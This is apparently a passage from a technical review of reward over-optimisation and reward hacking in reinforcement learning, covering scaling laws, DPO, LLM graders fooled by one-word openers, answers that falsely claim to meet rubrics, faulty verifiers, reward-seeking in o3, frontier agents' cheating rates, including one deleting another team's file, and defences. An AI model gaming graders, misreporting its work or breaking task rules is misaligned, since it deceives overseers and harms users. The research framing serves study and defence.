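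Adding a KL penalty to the reward raised the policy's proxy score at a given distance, but not its gold score. The penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Replying to readers online as leogao, Gao expressed less confidence in this result than in the others because it depended on the training settings.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so a safe KL distance measured with one method can't be applied to the other.

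### What a synthetic gold model cannot show

The experiment defines the gold score as the truth, so it can't detect the gold model's own mistakes. In the riddle, the gold model gives the pothole a higher score than the sponge, so the policy that answers "a pothole" has improved by that standard.

Real training also has a gap between the labels people give and what they want. People may prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao suggests in an online summary that this gap may account for most of the difficulty of specifying a goal, but the experiment leaves it out. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, so they may make some of the same mistakes. If they do, the measured fall in quality would be smaller than the fall as people would judge it.

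Even the shape of the curve depends on which model serves as gold. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as gold and the other nine as proxies. When the model trained on unaltered labels was gold, its score hardly fell under best-of-n sampling. When the model trained with 15% of the labels reversed was gold, its score fell noticeably with nearly every proxy. A curve that doesn't fall may therefore be due to the choice of gold model.

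Gao and colleagues assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can. It is much less safe to assume this of models now than it was in 2022.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. One might hope that having no proxy to exploit would prevent over-optimisation.

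Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

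Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as d increases than that either formula is correct.

Rafailov and colleagues give a small example of how a policy can go wrong without a proxy. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy does too. Because neither comparison involves C, the loss is equally low whether the trained policy gives A and B 50% each or gives them 5% each and C the remaining 90%.

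### Low training error, high loss afterwards

Designers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out comparisons. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that this can mislead, because a reward model that fits its training data well may still produce a policy with high regret, which means the policy earns much less true reward than the best one available.

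Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers are ordinary, with true rewards between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores them all perfectly. The remaining answer is strange and has a true reward of −10, but the reward model scores it as 10. The average error over the starting policy's answers is only 20/1,000, or 0.02. But the policy with the highest proxy reward always gives the strange answer, so it gets a true reward of −10.

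The policy gets there at a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9. If the strange answer were one in a million, the average error would be 0.00002 and the divergence 13.8. Making the average error a thousand times smaller therefore only doubles the divergence needed to reach the exploit. Shapira and colleagues likewise show that, in training under a KL penalty, a few rare answers with extremely high scores can cause a behaviour to become rarer under weak optimisation but more common under strong optimisation.

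More data doesn't help if it compares the wrong pairs of answers. Suppose A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. The data contain thousands of comparisons between A and B but only one between A and C. Under the standard model of noisy preferences, C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the reward that best fits the data gives C as high a score as the model allows, and training then picks C. The average loss is 0.27, however many comparisons between A and B the designer collects.

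In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that the fitted reward converges to the true one when errors are weighted by how well the data cover them. But in some cases, the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy's true reward on average, however much data there is. The shortfall does shrink with more data if the designer lowers the scores of answers that the data barely cover.

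Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, training may never reach the best policy, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits the answers the policy gives later. They propose refitting the reward model during training, with more weight on comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to give. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this raised the win rate on summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

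It is less clear that the re-weighted comparisons were responsible. In a separate single run, measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep training stable, Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million to one into 1.014. The theoretical argument for re-weighting is stronger than the experimental evidence.

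A proxy reward model's test accuracy still gives some indication of the gold score that optimising against it will produce. Across their pairs of gold and proxy models, Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results, especially under reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further from its starting point.

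### How much optimisation the data can support

The safe distance might also depend on the amount of data. A thousand comparisons will probably miss a strange answer that turns up once in a million, and reaching such an answer takes a KL divergence of about 14. If most exploits are answers too rare to appear in the data, the safe KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

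Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a result of this form in a simplified model. The gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons, and each answer has a chance p of being relevant to a new prompt. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, its average gain in gold reward is at most

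σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

The second limit comes from counting the relevant answers that the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and they give the policy no useful information about any others. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons and a suitable proxy can come within a constant factor of the bound.

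If σ = 1 and p = 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.9, and a million support at most 4.5. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to the useful KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the limit K grow like ln(pM). Their rule doesn't give a specific value for K, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

Unlike Gao and colleagues' curves, the bound levels off and never falls. In the constructions that nearly reach the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, so optimising further can't hurt on average. The theorem proves that moving beyond a certain distance gains nothing, but it doesn't explain why optimising against real reward models, which fall short of that ideal, makes policies worse.

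Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The highest gold score reached with each proxy grew roughly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain ln M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The data therefore support slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit may come partly from a greater variety of prompts. They selected or re-weighted answers from fixed collections and trained no policy, so the results don't test how far reinforcement learning can safely go.

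For a much more capable agent, the fall in true reward could be severe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever leads to the outcomes with the highest proxy reward. Under the paper's conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. In the same setting, random behaviour is safe and an agent with suitably limited capabilities achieves valuable outcomes. This pattern resembles the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves, but the result is a proof about an abstract model, and it is an open question how well real tasks meet its conditions.

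### When the score is a multiplier

The experiments by Gao and colleagues, and by Wen and Aouad and their colleagues, used the learned score as the whole reward, apart from any KL penalty. None of them measured what happens when the score multiplies a base reward. Rare, overrated behaviour is still a danger in that case, but multiplying by a weight of at most 1 changes how strong the incentive is.

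The formula for training under a KL penalty, used earlier for the drawers, shows roughly how much it matters whether the score is the whole reward or a weight on progress. It multiplies each behaviour's starting share by e^(r/λ), where r is the behaviour's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an exploit makes up one in 1,000 of the starting policy's attempts, and all the others are honest and earn 1. If the score is the whole reward and has no upper limit, the exploit might earn 10, and it makes up half of all attempts once λ falls to about 1.3. If the score is a weight that can't exceed 1, and the exploit makes 1.5 times as much progress as honest behaviour, it earns at most 1.5 and reaches half only at a λ of about 0.07, a penalty 18 times weaker. With such a weight, an exploit that makes less progress than honest behaviour becomes rarer at any λ.

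The weight's upper limit therefore delays the exploit or rules it out. But if the exploit does come to make up more than half of all attempts, the KL divergence at that point is 2.8 in both cases. Multiplying the reward by the weight changes the policy's incentive to diverge that far, but doesn't change how far it must diverge to reach the exploit.

Gao and colleagues' coefficients are unlikely to apply to a robot like the cheetah. Their language model could already write reasonable answers, and the proxy had learned from similar ones, so its scores became less reliable as the policy moved away from such answers. The cheetah starts with random movements, and its policy has to change a lot before it does anything useful. CLIP never trained on pictures of those random movements, and might well score a running robot more accurately than a tangled one. If so, distance from the starting policy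 is a poor guide to how reliable the score is.

A multiplier has to be accurate, but its scores also have to differ clearly between better and worse answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly, if it gives them all nearly the same score. A less accurate model whose scores differ more can raise the true reward faster. CLIP's graded score for the cheetah had this problem because it was nearly constant.

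Countdown-Code would be a good place to measure the missing curve, because its original test file supplies a true reward without a gold model. One could freeze VARL's discriminator partway through training, keep optimising the product, and plot true accuracy against d. Repeating this with the sum, and with the discriminator's score alone, would show whether multiplying moves the peak to a larger d or only makes the policy take longer to reach it.

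## Language models that grade other models in training

The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments learned from comparisons between answers. A chat model can score answers without that training, because a designer can describe in words what to look for. This makes it useful for answers that no program can check, such as medical advice or a derivation in physics.

A language model can grade against a reference or against a rubric. With a reference, the grader sees the question, a correct answer and the policy's answer, and replies yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. It can accept "three quarters" where the reference has 0.75, which a program that compares text would reject. A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. The grader decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is

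R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights).

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has three positive criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and a weight of −4 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 8/10, or 0.8. If it also recommends the dangerous dose, it scores 0.4.

### Openers that pass as answers

A language model grader can be fooled even when it is given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with nothing after them. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them as correct. The KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply at the same time, so monitoring it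 would have revealed the problem in this case.

They then tried ten near-empty answers on a range of graders. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were opening words or phrases in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The table shows how often some of the graders accepted them on a set of factual and common-sense questions.

| Grader | Average over ten answers | Most successful answer |
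| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge (trained as a grader) | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

A policy that always writes the same opener gets an average reward equal to the opener's false positive rate, while an honest policy gets an average reward equal to the share of questions it answers correctly. With Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, a policy that solves fewer than about 70% of the questions therefore gets more reward from the best opener than from answering honestly. With o1 as the grader, the threshold is about 3%, which still matters on very hard problems. A policy can also exceed these averages if it learns which questions the opener works on and answers the rest honestly.

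Larger graders were often easier to fool. Asking the grader to reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts didn't reliably help, but removing the question from the grader's prompt did. This may be because a strong model that sees both the question and the reference checks whether the reference is right and gives little attention to the answer it is grading.

To repair the grader, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical one is a statement that we need to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples, and trained two Qwen models on the combined set. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, accepted none of the ten near-empty answers on the questions in the table. On a harder set of open questions,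 it accepted up to 2.9%, and the 32-billion-parameter model accepted up to 5.1%. The smaller model still agreed closely with human graders, with a kappa of 0.90 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Ordinary grading examples provided part of the protection. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those alone accepted the test strings at most 0.5% of the time on the questions in the table, but up to 11.5% of the time on the open questions, where the truncated answers made the most difference. All these rates come from ten fixed strings, and a policy in training can produce many others.

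### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A model graded against a rubric can game the grader in a different way, by saying that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on health and science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. In the first method, the model imitated complete answers that a larger teacher model wrote while seeing the rubric. In the second, called on-policy distillation (OPD), the model wrote its own answers, and the teacher, which again saw the rubric, supplied its probabilities for each next token.

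On the science questions, the model prepared by imitation increasingly described its own answers during reinforcement learning instead of improving them. One task was to derive a formula for the probability of each arrangement of particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. This model wrote that it had presented the count and derived the distribution, and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave it 1.000. The model prepared by OPD wrote actual equations and got 0.648.

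After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for phrases of this kind flagged 75.2% of answers from the first model and 1.7% from the second. Wang and colleagues then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, but told it not to give credit for claims alone. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. Since only the flagged answers could change, the first model's flagged answers lost about 0.57 each on average.

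The damage looks much smaller in the main comparison, where a different grader, GPT-4o-mini, had to quote text from the answer to support its marks. On the same science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model prepared by imitation scored 0.815 and one prepared by OPD scored 0.829. The change of grader may explain the smaller damage, or the scores may come from an earlier point in training. The habit probably came from the teacher, since an answer written to satisfy a rubric will sometimes mention the rubric. On Countdown-Code, too, a few bad examples before reinforcement learning were enough to start widespread cheating.

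### Why new weights do not help

A designer who sees an agent gaming a rubric might try giving more weight to the important criteria. Suppose an honest answer meets the first two of three criteria, and an empty answer contains a sentence that persuades the grader that it meets all three.

| Weights | Honest answer | Empty answer with the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
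| 2, 3, 5 | 0.50 | 1 |

The claim earns full marks in every row because the formula divides by the total weight, so new weights change only the honest answer's score. If the claim works on only some criteria, moving weight to the others helps, but the designer has to know which criteria it fails on, and the criteria it works on then count for less.

Multiplying the criteria, so that an answer earns nothing unless it meets all of them, also depends on the grader's errors being independent. If a false claim had an independent 30% chance of passing each of five criteria, it would pass all five only 0.24% of the time. But if the grader mistakes the claim for a true one 30% of the time, and then passes it on every criterion, the claim gets full marks 30% of the time. Five criteria marked by one grader can therefore amount to a single check. A gate that rewards good style only in correct answers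 has the same weakness if one grader judges both style and correctness.

A new criterion with a negative weight for unsupported claims would be more useful, as long as the grader applies it. It would work much like the extra instruction Wang and colleagues used when they regraded the answers.

### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

Regrading gives a second opinion, not the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward of every answer. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action depending on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations, and a language model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 combinations of values, so a program can check them all and find the smallest sets of features that settle the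 decision whatever values the others take.

The exact reward combines precision P, the share of the named features that matter, with recall R, the share of a sufficient set that the answer names. Leaving aside small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, it is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose three features determine a decision. An answer that names exactly those three scores 1. An answer that names those three and five others has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the named features are sufficient gives both answers full marks, so a policy can pad its explanations without losing reward.

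Arunkumar and colleagues built seven faulty verifiers and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every attempt. The model started with a true reward of 0.731. The table shows the exact verifier and three of the faulty ones. "Wrong preference" is how often a verifier scores the worse of two test answers higher, with ties counting as half.

| Verifier used in training | Wrong preference | Its own score after training | True reward after training |
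| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0% | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the named features sufficient? | 20.8% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 13.2% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 50.4% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model exploited the second and third verifiers by padding its answers. Under the sufficiency check, it ended up naming an average of 7.5 features in one run and 8.6 in another. True reward finished 0.204 lower than with training on the exact reward. Only 0.064 of that gap was a drop below the starting level, and the rest was improvement that training on the exact reward produced and this check did not. Training would still have looked very successful to a designer who watched only the verifier's score.

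The fourth verifier had more wrong preferences than any other, but the model didn't exploit it. Nearly every answer stated the right decision and so earned a reward of 1. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the answers earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from.

Random errors also did less harm than you would expect from how often they occurred. One verifier had a 30% chance of misreading each feature and got 30.8% of preferences wrong, more than the sufficiency check did. The noise tests on FoG could not measure this difference between random errors and a blind spot. Verifiers that confused related features or used a slightly outdated set of rules got only about 2% to 5% of preferences wrong. Two training runs with a verifier that confused related features still reached true rewards of 0.844 and 0.806.

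Using a language model as the grader did no harm either. This seems to contradict the results with near-empty answers, but here the grader only identified which features an answer named, and the program then checked whether they were the right ones. An opener like "Solution" names no features, so it would earn little even if the language model would rate it highly.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model family, other hardware and other training settings. The sufficiency check led to a lower true reward than the exact check in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the loss varied a lot and did not replicate, so the direction of the error is a better warning than its size. These verifiers gave too much reward for something the model could easily do more of.

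### When a hack outgrows a correct answer

A verifier that accepts both a correct answer and a hack rewards them equally, so it isn't obvious why training should favour the hack. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and that training follows the average gradient without sampling noise. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Then q grows exactly when

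(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0.

Here g, h and n are the directions of parameter change that make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The first term is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks tend to be self-reinforcing once they are common.

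The condition is easier to understand if every possible answer has its own parameter. For one hack and k equally common correct answers, it becomes q > 1/(k + 1), where q is the hack's share of accepted answers. The hack's share therefore grows when it is more common than any single correct answer. It must start above half if there is one correct answer, but only above a tenth if there are nine correct wordings. Training reinforces the answers it samples, so a hack with a fixed wording has all of its reinforcement applied to one answer, while the reinforcement for correct answers is split among their wordings. "Solution" is an extreme case because the same word also works on different questions.

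This drift comes from the path training takes. The optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their starting proportions, as follows from the formula used earlier for the drawers.

A growing share of hacks among accepted answers doesn't always mean fewer correct answers, because the number of accepted answers is growing too. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers and a fifth of those are hacks, so 40% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 52%, correctness falls only if the share of hacks passes about 23%. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model whose reward from the verifier rose while its correctness fell.

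They prove that the training record can't reveal this in general. If every accepted answer were correct, the verifier would give the same rewards, so the gradients and the answers would look the same too. The proof assumes that the monitor knows nothing about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. A person who reads the answer "Solution" can see that it solves nothing, but that judgement is information the verifier did not supply.

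### Reward-seeking in frontier models

So far, models have found their graders' mistakes by trial and error during training. A more capable model can also reason about what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a model from late in a training run for a random odd number. The prompt also contained some stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

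A model is reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to measure because, as Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To separate the two motives, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.

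The "grader gap" is the difference between how often the two copies write list comprehensions. If the first copy writes them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Measuring a single copy wouldn't be enough, because a model might write more list comprehensions just from reading so much about them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The grader gap tended to rise during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more late in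 the run than early on.

To check the method, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model can learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeker behaves well if it believes that good behaviour earns the reward.

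### Lower cheating rates in the newest models

For most of 2026, reports on cheating by AI models were discouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for actions that broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests and found them in all five models it tested, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model it had tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

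Results published in December look much better for some developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, but 8.0% and 18.6% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, down from 14.1% for Opus 5. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is considerable (the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%) but small compared with the gap between the best and worst models.

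Cheating here includes more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

These low rates are compatible with the rise in reward-seeking. The o3 versions had no safety training, whereas the tracker tests finished products. The two studies also measure different things. Suppose two models each cheat in 1% of runs, and both then train on documents saying that graders reward cheating. If one still cheats in 1% of runs and the other now cheats in 60%, only the second is a reward-seeker, but the tracker would have given both the same score before that training. Penalising cheating during training could produce either kind of model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out four months after the study by Højmark and colleagues, so the study doesn't include a grader gap for it, and its low rate may well reflect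 a real improvement.

The wording of a test also matters. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told the earlier GPT-6 Astra that a game would evaluate its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final report. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five games. It may simply have misunderstood what it was allowed to do in the earlier games. But the definition also made clear what the test was meant to measure, so a reward-seeking model would have avoided the engine too.

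## Defences and how well they have worked

Few tasks allow a scorer as reliable as an exact program, so designers also need defences for when the scorer is wrong. They can limit how far training goes, combine several scorers, keep correcting the scorer, or control which parts of the network learn from suspicious behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on rewards without multiplication, so their effect on a multiplied reward must largely be inferred.

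### Stopping before the true reward can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for when to stop training. The rule uses the geometry behind Skalse and colleagues' theorem, in which policies are points in the space of visit counts and rewards are directions. All possible policies together form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. The policy then has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

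Suppose the proxy points east and the true reward points 60° north of east. Each unit of movement east gains 1 of proxy reward and 0.5 of true reward. If the policy then reaches a face that forces it to travel 50° south of east, each unit still gains 0.64 of proxy reward but loses 0.34 of true reward.

A designer who doesn't know the true direction may still know that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. If the policy travels at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward could be as far as θ + φ from the direction of travel. It can fall only if θ + φ exceeds 90°, which is the same as

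cos φ < sin θ.

If the proxy has length 1, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance equals cos φ, so the designer can measure it and stop training when it drops below sin θ. In the example, sin 60° is 0.87 and the policy gains only 0.64 per unit of distance along the face, so training stops when the policy reaches the face.

This caution can sacrifice true reward. If the true reward had pointed 60° south of east, sliding along the face would have gained 0.98 of true reward per unit, and the rule would have missed that gain. The researchers tested the rule in grid worlds and other small simulated environments, with 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of these combinations. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

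The experiments gave the stopping rule the correct angle, but a designer would have to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection. The rule also guards only against a fall in total true reward. When Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer's score, successes and wrong-drawer openings increased together. If the true reward counted only successes, it was still rising, so even a perfect stopping rule would have let training continue while wrong-drawer openings increased.

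### Penalising changes in the states visited

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that the trained and starting policies take in the same state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that small changes in action can lead to very different states. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient under a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the starting policy by this measure, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

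They instead penalise changes in how often the policy visits each state or takes each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of

(new share of time) / (old share of time) − 1

over what the trained policy does. If a robot used to be upside down 1% of the time and is now upside down half the time, the KL divergence is 1.6 and the χ² divergence is 24. If it used to be upside down only 0.01% of the time, these become 3.9 and about 2,500. The χ² penalty is therefore much harsher on behaviour that used to be very rare.

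Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. If the proxy and true rewards have correlation r under the starting policy, and the proxy reward rises by P, then the true reward rises by at least

(P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

with both rewards measured in standard deviations. For r = 0.8, P = 2 and χ² = 4, the guaranteed improvement is 1. If the policy has to move to χ² = 16 to achieve the same rise in proxy reward, the limit is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

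The table shows the true reward in four simulations. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Watering tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
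| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The largest benefit was in the insulin simulation, where the usual penalty failed to improve on the starting policy. These results are for the penalty strength that worked best, which would be harder for a designer to choose without the true reward. A chatbot that gives a single answer visits no later states, so only the change from KL to χ² matters. This change raised the average score from 16.81 to 16.94, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs with KL.

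This defence needs a starting policy that already behaves acceptably, such as the model of human driving that Laidlaw and colleagues used for the traffic simulation. The cheetah starts with random movements, so penalising it for departing from them would mostly stop it from learning to run.

### When a KL penalty costs almost nothing

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more for true quality than stopping early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can also fail completely. If the scorer's errors have a heavy tail, some policies get an enormous average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no more true reward than it gets.

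A policy can raise its average score by 10 by occasionally giving an answer with a hugely inflated score, such as 1,000 in 1% of cases or a million in 0.001% of cases. The table shows the KL divergence if the starting policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^−t (a light tail).

| Inflated score | How often the policy earns it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
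| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, a more extreme exploit incurs a smaller penalty because the policy can use it less often. The exploit's rarity under the starting policy cancels this advantage when the tail is light.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores mostly appeared to have light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. Using the best example they found in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme errors.

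Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues can prove that optimisation keeps improving the true reward only if the errors are also independent of quality. They suggest that this condition failed in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where quality fell. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a KL penalty throughout, but their model still learned to hack tasks in programming, medical advice and biography.

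A reward with an upper limit can't produce this extreme failure. FoG's weight is at most 1 and METRA limits each step's reward to about 1, so a 200-step episode earns at most about 200, however badly CLIP misjudges the pictures. This protection requires limits on both the weight and the base reward. If the base reward were financial profit, a single huge gain could dominate the weighted reward even with a weight below 1. Capping the profit would remove that risk, but, as Kwa and colleagues note, the agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

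### Using several scorers

If scorers make different mistakes, a designer can train several and distrust any behaviour they disagree on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose three scorers rate the cheetah, which makes 1 unit of progress per step when running and 1.5 when tumbling. The table shows the reward per step, which is progress multiplied by the combined score. The last column subtracts twice the variance.

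| Behaviour | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tumbling that fools one scorer | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Tumbling that fools two | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Tumbling that fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

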